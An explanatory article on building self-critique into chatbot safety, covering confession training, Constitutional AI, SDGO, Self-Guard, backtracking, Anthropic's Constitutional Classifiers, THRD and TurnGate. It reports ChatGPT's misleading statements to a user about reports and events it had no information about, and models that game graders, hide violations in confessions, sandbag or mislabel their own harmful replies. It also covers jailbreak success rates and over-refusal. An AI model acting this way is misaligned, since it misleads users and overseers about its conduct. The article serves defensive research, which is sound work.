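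OpenAI could not have sent every flagged message to a person. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and when cases are that rare, even a good detector's alarms are mostly false. But the classifiers flagged most of ChatGPT's messages in the sample from Brooks's conversation, so if the sample is typical, the conversation would have stood out. A rule that counts flags across a whole conversation should raise far fewer false alarms than one that reacts to each message.

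### Text about an action and the action itself

A chatbot can report a conversation only if its developer has connected the model to software that sends reports. The model then writes a request in a fixed format, the application carries it out, and the result is added to the transcript. Without that connection, no report is sent when the model writes that it is escalating the conversation. The two cases can look identical to the user, so the best sign of a real report is something the model didn't write, such as an email from the company.

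OpenAI's monitoring runs separately from what ChatGPT writes about it. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, analyse users' content and behaviour, and the company then assesses the accounts and conversations they flag. These systems could flag a conversation in which ChatGPT never mentioned safety.

Somebody also has to act on a report. Brooks's messages reached OpenAI's support team, which first explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. When he objected, the team sent general advice about hallucinations and suggested rating bad responses with a thumbs-down. He then sent files of excerpts, and Adler found no sign that anyone able to change the product had read them. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the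 product responds to people in distress.

### Training a model to report its own violations

OpenAI has tried to make a model's statements about its own conduct more reliable by training them separately. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a "confession", a second output that the developer requests after the model's answer. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

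During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a task can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it, which removes the usual incentive to hide a violation.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. As defined, this is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. The share of violations that the confessions missed is

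$$\frac{P(\text{violation and no confession})}{P(\text{violation})}$$

The confessions missed 8.8% of the violations if the model broke its instructions in half of the cases, and 44% if it broke them in one case in ten. The 4.4% figure is also an average over several tests, so the result on any one of them could be worse.

A model could also learn to deceive the judge that scores its confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that telling the truth is usually easier. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, cheating earns more reward on the task. Denying it in the confession might also fool the judge half the time, but the model can prove that it cheated by pointing to the trick in its code. If the judge accepts such an admission more than half the time, admitting the cheating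 earns more reward than denying it.

One experiment supports this. OpenAI trained a model against a weak judge on writing tasks that prescribed the number of words in each sentence. The model learned to put the required number in brackets after each sentence, regardless of the real count, and this fooled the judge more and more often. Although the same weak judge scored the model's confessions, they became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all of its violations.

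A wrong word count is easy to prove, though. If a violation is subtle, the judge may never notice that the confession omits it. Suppose the judge would catch the omission one time in 100, but would misunderstand an honest account and mark it down one time in ten. The model would then get more reward by confessing a small fault and leaving out the serious one.

Confessions also fail when the model doesn't realise that it did anything wrong. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed violations to such confusion or to ambiguous instructions. This is encouraging for detecting deliberate cheating, but less so for jailbreaks, where a user's false story may have persuaded the model that its answer was acceptable. OpenAI describes tests for scheming, cheating, broken instructions and hallucinations, but not for multi-turn jailbreaks. The model also confesses in the same session in which it wrote the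 answer, and other experiments found that models judge their own text leniently in that setting.

Even an honest confession has two further limits. Barak and colleagues point out that its fixed structure may leave out problems nobody thought to ask about, which a model's written reasoning might reveal. It also comes after the answer, so it reports misbehaviour without preventing it. Its advantage over a warning to the user is that the developer reads it and can act on it, for instance by having software use it as a signal.

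### Does a fluent warning show understanding?

A chatbot's clear explanation of why its last answer was dangerous does not prove that it understands the danger. The model could write a good warning without having assessed the answer at all. Language models are trained on many safety notices, apologies and incident reports, and a user who asks for a warning has already indicated what the reply should look like.

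Fluency is weak evidence that a model's warning is reliable. ChatGPT's messages to Brooks were detailed and used the right vocabulary for an incident report, but they described events the model had no information about. A confession about word counts is better evidence because the model identified which instruction it had broken and noted that its first sentence didn't have 12 words. A stock apology would not include those details.

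The value of a warning depends partly on how often the model also writes one after harmless answers. If a model asked for a warning writes one after 95% of harmful answers and 90% of harmless ones, the warning is almost no evidence that an answer is harmful. If it retracts 20% of harmful answers unprompted and only 1% of harmless ones, it misses most of the harmful answers, but each retraction is much stronger evidence of harm.

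The medical results are mixed by this standard. GPT-3.5 Turbo's disclaimers seem to have depended much more on the topic of the question than on the danger of a wrong answer. GPT-4 Turbo added a disclaimer to 34% of its answers about mammograms overall and to 52% when the image was in the most suspicious category, so the content had some influence. Across the image tests, the more accurate models added fewer disclaimers, so a missing warning is poor evidence that a model misinterpreted the image.

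Both explanations can be true. In earlier experiments, models could often tell harmful text from harmless text, and a model that has detected harm will still warn about it in familiar phrases. To check whether a warning depends on the answer, a tester could change the one detail that makes the answer dangerous and ask again. If the model writes the same warning about the harmless version, it was responding to the request or the topic.

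Even a warning that passes this test may show only that the model can read the transcript, which another model could do as well. Barak and colleagues think a confessing model might do better than an outsider because it can draw on the internal activity from when it wrote the answer. They haven't yet tested whether a model's reports on its own answers are more accurate than its reports on another model's. In one of their tests, models could gain by deliberately performing badly. After training, many of the apparently missed confessions were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it did so to avoid a high score.

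## How can self-critique be built into a chatbot's defences, and what must be added?

A model's judgement of its own answers protects people best when it takes effect before the user reads them. Developers can use that judgement to train the model, cut a reply short or withhold it. They also need checks that don't depend on the model's verdict, because the model may be misled by a user's false story or judge its own text too leniently. In December 2025, Anthropic tried one such system of classifiers on real traffic. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, and testers found one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours.

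### Following one reply through the system

Suppose a user asks nine questions that are each acceptable, then a tenth whose answer would complete a harmful plan. The developer has several chances to stop that answer.

| Stage | What the model's own judgement can do | What the user has already read |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Make a refusal more likely in every later conversation | Nothing |
| Before the reply | Assess the conversation and decide whether to answer | Nine answers |
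| During the reply | Discard an unsafe opening and start again | Nine answers, and the opening if it appears as the model writes it |
| Before display | Withhold the finished reply | Nine answers |
| After the session | Flag the conversation for the company | All ten answers |

A check that runs after the model replies has more evidence than one that runs before, because the same question can lead to general advice or to exact instructions. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) studies a detector that reads only the user's messages and acts before the model writes anything, so it can't use evidence from the reply. But if the model can run code or send files, an early check may be the only useful one, since a single reply could set off something irreversible.

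### Training on the model's own criticism

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, was an early way to build self-critique into training. The researchers gave harmful requests to a model trained to be helpful, and it often answered them. They then showed the model its answer and a written principle, and asked it to criticise the answer by that principle and rewrite it accordingly. They could repeat this with other principles. Finally, they trained a model on the rewritten answers so that it would give a safe answer at the first attempt.

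In a second phase, the model compared answers instead of rewriting them. Given two answers to the same request, it chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices were used to train a separate reward model, which then scored the chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes highly scored behaviour more likely.

When self-critique is used during training, users of the finished chatbot never see the criticism or wait for it. However, this training can correct only the problems the critic detects, and it makes refusals more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

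SDGO, the method that Ding and colleagues developed to close the gap between recognising harm and avoiding it, uses the model's judgement directly as a reward. The model answers a request, then judges whether the request was harmful and whether its reply was. The two verdicts determine the score:

| The model's verdict on the request | It calls its reply safe | It calls its reply harmful |
|---|---|---|
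| Harmful | +1 | −1 |
| Safe | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The model also judges whether the reply was appropriate. If it rates a reply safe but inappropriate, the sign of the score flips, so refusing a harmless question scores −0.5. Without this rule, the model could earn rewards by refusing everything.

For each request the model writes eight replies, and training compares each score $s_i$ with the others:

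$$\tilde A_i=\frac{s_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the eight scores and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. If two replies to a jailbreak are refusals that score +1 and six are harmful answers that score −1, the average is −0.5. The refusals then get about +1.7 and the harmful answers about −0.6. Training makes such refusals more likely, and after each round the improved model writes the replies for the next round.

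After three rounds, the attack success rate (ASR) over four jailbreak methods fell from 34% to 0% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 81% to 0% on Qwen2.5 7B. Both models had been trained on these same four methods. With new harmful requests and two methods not used in training, Qwen's rates fell from 32% to 4% and from 20% to 0%. None of the tests used a multi-turn jailbreak.

The model could game this scoring by labelling its own harmful reply safe. It would then receive +1 instead of −1, and training would make it a worse judge. A separate GPT-based judge measured the success rates, so this mislabelling can't explain the improvement on the tested jailbreaks. The risk remains for harmful content that the model tends to label as safe.

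Another experiment suggests that teaching a model to label harm doesn't by itself teach it to refuse. Ding and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen on 2,520 examples of labelling harmful prompts. In the original model, this lowered the attack success rate only from 51% to 46%. In the model already trained with SDGO, the rate fell from 3% to 0%. This fits their claim that SDGO ties the two abilities together, though 3 points is a small difference.

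### Deciding before the reply and backing out of it

Some newer methods have the model assess the conversation at every turn before it answers. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model first writes what the user really seems to want and whether helping could cause real harm, then commits to complying or refusing before it writes its reply. Safety training mostly affects how a text begins, and the method uses this known weakness by putting the decision at the beginning.

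A model can decide correctly and still do something else, as reasoning models do when they recognise a harmful request and then reason their way to answering it. *TRACE* (2026) trains a model to look for signs of manipulation across the whole dialogue. It includes a consistency reward that compares the reply with the right action for that conversation, so spotting the manipulation isn't enough to earn the full reward.

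Researchers proposed backtracking in 2024 to deal with replies that have already started badly. They train the model on examples in which an unsafe opening is followed by a special marker and then a safe reply. When the model later writes the marker, the software discards the part of the reply before it. This gives the model a way to stop in the situation *PARDEN* describes, where a model that has begun to comply keeps complying.

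A false alarm does less harm with backtracking than with a filter. If the model discards a harmless opening by mistake, it can still write a helpful answer on the second attempt, and the user only waits a little longer. The main drawback is that many chatbots display text as the model writes it, so the user may read the unsafe opening before it disappears. A developer can avoid this by delaying the display. Backtracking also can't remove anything from earlier turns, and it works only if the model detects the harm while writing.

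### A tag that software can act on

A model's judgement of its own reply can prevent harm only if software acts on it. In *SELF-GUARD*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models to end every reply with a tag marking it as harmful or harmless. A filter of fewer than ten lines of code removes the tag and shows the reply if it is marked harmless, or replaces the reply with a fixed message if it is marked harmful. Unlike *LLM Self Defense* and PARDEN, this method needs no second request to a model, only a few extra tokens.

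The training has two stages. The model first learns to explain why a text is harmful or harmless, and then learns to add the tag to its own answers. Models that skipped the second stage never added tags, and skipping the first raised one model's ASR from 7.15% to 18.85%.

On nine jailbreak methods and plain harmful requests, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 61.1% to 5.2% for one version of Vicuna, an early open model, and from 57.8% to 7.15% for another. In many of the remaining "successes", the model had given a harmless reply to a harmful question and tagged the reply correctly. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, the refusal rate stayed at 6.5% for the first version and rose from 5.5% to 8% for the second.

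Results were much weaker on a broader collection of jailbreaks, where the rates fell only from 56.1% to 38.2% and from 44.7% to 28.9%. This is partly because the collection includes topics such as financial advice, which OpenAI's policy restricted but which isn't necessarily harmful. When Wang and colleagues added training examples for the restricted topics, which taught the model what the policy covered, the rates fell below 10%.

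Self-Guard encourages the model to answer everything in detail and relies on the model's own tag to identify harmful answers. If the model tags a harmful answer as harmless, the user receives it in full. The model also writes the tag in the same reply as the answer, and Khullar and colleagues found that GPT-5 was least able to tell its good work from its bad when it judged the work in the same reply. Training on tagged examples may make the model less lenient towards its own answers, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure this.

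### What an independent classifier adds

A separate classifier can judge an answer without having to fulfil the request or stay consistent with earlier answers of its own. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's version, which uses one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier runs while the model is writing, so it can stop a reply partway. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. When a new threat appears, developers can change the list and generate new examples.

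*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Its successor made three changes. The first was an exchange classifier, which judges the output in the context of the conversation because a reply can look innocent on its own. With this change, testers found serious vulnerabilities at about half the previous rate, but the classifiers needed 50% more computation.

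To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues put a check that uses little compute in front of one that uses more. Most exchanges pass the first check and skip the second. The first check can be oversensitive, because flagging an exchange only sends it on for a closer look.

In the final system, the cheap check is a linear probe, a simple formula that reads the target model's internal activity. At each token $t$ it estimates the probability of harm as

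$$p_t=\sigma(W^\top\psi_t+b)$$

where $\psi_t$ is the list of numbers that represents the text so far inside the model, $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and the function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The model has already computed $\psi_t$ in order to write its reply, so the probe costs almost nothing.

The probe comes close to self-critique because it uses the model's own representation of the conversation. It doesn't ask the model for an opinion, which leading questions or a tendency to agree with the user could distort. The probe could also catch cases where the model represents the harm but still answers. But it isn't wholly independent, since Yong and Bach found that a model's excuses can weaken its internal representation of harm.

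When the probe raises an alarm, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines their scores:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe and the classifier worked better together than either did alone. They tended to make different mistakes, whereas two separate classifiers were more likely to make the same ones.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without letting it affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, or fewer than one in 100 of the flagged exchanges. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the rate of wrongful refusals is at most 0.05%. Scientists may face a higher rate, because the probe by itself flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

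The new design accounts for only part of the improvement from 0.38% to 0.05%. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The reduction in computation is more clearly due to the new design, which needs 3.5% as much as the rebuilt system.

Testers tried to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. In about 198,000 attempts on the final system, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no attack that worked on all eight questions. They had found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design.

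These counts are too small to establish how much safer the final system is. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The classifiers also cover only the weapons in their constitution, so they don't protect against attacks like the one on the electrical grid in GAO's test.

### Reading the whole conversation

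Two defences from 2026 deal specifically with harm that builds up over several turns. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, use prompts alone and don't retrain anything. At each turn, one prompt rates the risk of the new message from 1 to 5, another looks for escalation in the history, and a third sometimes asks whether the model's reply could help with later harm. The program combines the rating $R_i$ with the warnings from the previous turn:

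$$F_i=R_i+\left(1-\frac{R_i-1}{4}\right)\Omega_{i-1}$$

The term $\Omega_{i-1}$ is zero if neither the history nor the last reply raised concern. In that case, a message rated 3 has a score of 3, and the model answers cautiously. If the earlier warnings add up to 2, the score of the same message becomes $3+0.5\times2=4$, which is above the refusal threshold of 3.5. The model refuses a message rated 5 whatever came before.

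Ma and colleagues tested THRD on two small models against two automated multi-turn methods. It cut the attack success rate from 73–100% to 0.2–4.0%. Against one of the methods, THRD refused the opening message in only 18% of attacks on one model and 29% on the other, so checking only that message would have missed most attacks.

THRD checks the reply after the user has received it and uses the result only at the next turn. Ma and colleagues accept this because a single reply seldom completes a harmful plan. But if the tenth answer in the opening example completes the plan, the user will already have it when THRD detects the harm.

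Once THRD refuses one message, it refuses everything else in the session. This helps against persistent testers, since the attack success rate in one test rose from 1.6% to 5.2% without it. But it also means that a single false alarm permanently ends a harmless conversation, and a false alarm becomes more likely as the conversation gets longer. Ma and colleagues measured over-refusal with XSTest, whose questions are single messages, so their figures don't include this effect. Nor do they include the effect of THRD's penalty for scores that rise over three turns, which, as the formula is written, also applies to scores that stay level.

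Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, put the check between writing and display. Their monitor, TurnGate, reads the conversation, the new message and the reply that the user hasn't seen yet, and then passes or blocks the reply. It tries to find the first turn at which the conversation would contain enough to carry out a harmful goal $g$:

$$t^*=\min\{t:\ \text{Suff}(x_t,g)=1\}$$

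Here $x_t$ is everything the monitor reads at turn $t$, and Suff is 1 if a capable person could achieve the goal with it. In the earlier example of the anonymous complaint, $t^*$ is the turn when the chatbot adds the writer's occupation to the year of birth. Blocking earlier may turn away someone with innocent questions, and blocking later is useless.

To train the monitor to find that turn, Shen and colleagues had an automated attacker hold thousands of conversations with a commercial model and marked the turn at which each became sufficient. They paired these with equally technical conversations with harmless goals. On new conversations, TurnGate blocked 41.4% of the harmful ones at the right turn and 40.9% too early, and missed 17.7%. It let 83.4% of the harmless ones run to the end.

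Ready-made guard models did far worse. Llama Guard 3 missed 99.8% of the harmful conversations, and Qwen's guard model missed 78.8% while passing only slightly more of the harmless ones than TurnGate. GPT-5.2, prompted to judge the same conversations without special training, missed 78.7%. Evidently, even a capable model given the whole conversation can fail to detect harm spread across several messages.

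Shen and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a monitor has to read the chatbot's reply, but their main results don't isolate the effect of reading it. A differently prompted GPT-5.2 monitor that read only the user's messages missed fewer harmful conversations (41.2%), although it blocked twice as many harmless ones. Training on the exact turn seems to have helped a great deal, but that training carried over only partly to new subjects. A monitor trained on chemistry missed 50.3% of harmful conversations about cybersecurity, while one trained on cybersecurity missed 20.8%.

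### Over-refusal, cost and informed attackers

The results of these defences can't form a ranking, because the goals, models and attackers all differ.

| Defence | What it reads, and when it acts | Attack success | Harmless material refused | Cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDGO | The conversation, as the model answers | 34% to 0%; 81% to 0% | XSTest: 6% to 10%; 2% to 6% | None beyond the normal reply |
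| Self-Guard | The model's own reply, before display | 61.1% to 5.2%; 57.8% to 7.15% | XSTest: 6.5% to 6.5%; 5.5% to 8% | A few tokens |
| Constitutional Classifiers, older design | Input and output separately, during the reply | 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries | 0.38% of traffic in 2025; 0.073% when rebuilt | 23% more computation in 2025 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | The exchange in context, during the reply | 1 serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts | At most 0.05% of traffic | 3.5% of the rebuilt older system's |
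| THRD | New message and history before the reply; the reply afterwards | 73–100% to 0.2–4.0% | XSTest: 9.6% to 12.4%; 16.0% to 18.8% | About 15 to 22 seconds per turn |
| TurnGate | The conversation and the unseen reply, before display | 26% to just under 68%, depending on the attacker's budget | 16.6% of difficult harmless conversations | A small extra model at every turn |

The refusal rates in the table come from very different kinds of conversation. TurnGate was tested on harmless conversations that share technical vocabulary with the harmful ones, so it would block a much smaller share of ordinary chats about recipes and homework. Anthropic's 0.05% comes from traffic in which most requests presumably have nothing to do with weapons. Its classifiers would surely refuse more than 0.05% of TurnGate's harmless test conversations about chemistry.

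THRD's delay is the most serious practical drawback in the table. Ma and colleagues measured it on a single consumer graphics card, and a company could reduce it with better hardware. But THRD spends most of that time rereading the history, so the delay grows with the conversation. Shen and colleagues call TurnGate's delay negligible. But a monitor that judges finished replies also makes the user wait until the model has stopped writing, while Anthropic's classifiers can check text as it appears.

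A low ASR means most when the attackers knew about the defence and could look for its weaknesses. Anthropic's testers could do this and were told to get past the safeguards, and the only serious weakness they found in the final system took 30 hours to find. For an intermediate version, the main testing programme found no attack that worked on all eight questions, but outside experts later found one with considerable effort and automated tools. So even if one group of testers finds no such attack, a more skilled group might.

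TurnGate faced an automated attacker that changed its approach whenever the monitor blocked a reply. The attacker succeeded on 26% of the goals with the smallest budget and on just under 68% with a budget five times as large. Five independent tries with a 26% chance each would succeed at least once up to 78% of the time, so repetition can explain the increase. The attacker used the method that had produced TurnGate's training data, which probably helped the monitor.

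Ding and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues each tested a new defence with existing jailbreak methods that nobody had adapted to it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that attacks optimised against THRD could make it less effective. In 2024, human testers often beat defences that had mostly done well against automated methods, so SDGO and THRD need similar human testing before a developer relies on their near-zero attack success rates.

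### Harm spread over several sessions

All of these defences cover one session at most. A check on the session can still work after the conversation has ended. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), a study of picture stories that are hateful only when taken as a whole, recommends that providers keep the user's requests in order and judge their combined meaning before generating each new image. It treats detecting hate in finished stories as a second layer, for platforms that had no access to the conversation.

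If a user asks each question in a new session, the provider has to link the sessions to see the pattern. Each session may contain only weak evidence. For independent pieces of evidence, the odds that a user has a harmful aim are

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times L_1\times L_2\times\dots\times L_n$$

where $L_i$ states how many times likelier session $i$ is to come from such a user than from an innocent one. Suppose one user in 100,000 has a harmful aim and each suspicious session has $L=20$. After one session the probability is about 0.02%, but after three it is about 7%. Linking has made the evidence several hundred times stronger, and more than nine in ten of the users it picks out are still innocent.

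The real figure is probably worse, because sessions from the same person aren't independent. A chemistry teacher who asks one question about a toxic gas is likely to ask others, for the same good reason. A company that suspended accounts on this evidence would mostly suspend people with legitimate reasons like hers. It could reasonably use it to apply a stricter classifier or have a person review the account first.

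Action against an account can make the next session harder to start, which warnings and withheld replies cannot do. Even a suspension as late as the one in GAO's test could have interrupted someone who needed another week of questions. The effect depends on how easily a person can open a new account or share one with somebody whose history looks harmless.

Linking sessions reduces privacy for every user. To compare today's chat with one from last month, the company has to keep both, along with a record of who wrote them. Someone may have asked about a rash in one chat, a divorce in another and a problem with their employer in a third. A reviewer, a thief who steals the data or a court that orders the company to hand it over could learn far more about that person from all three chats than from any one of them.

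Companies can reduce this loss of privacy, but they then detect fewer attacks. They could delete the text and keep only a risk score for each session, but if an attacker spreads a harmful request thinly across sessions, every score is low and the text that would reveal the pattern is gone. They could link sessions only after one of them raises an alarm, but in the hardest cases none does. Short retention periods protect users, but a patient attacker can wait until the earlier sessions are deleted before continuing.

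Even a company that kept every conversation with its chatbot would not see what users asked elsewhere. A person can split their questions between different companies' chatbots, or use an open model on their own computer, where no provider reads the conversation.
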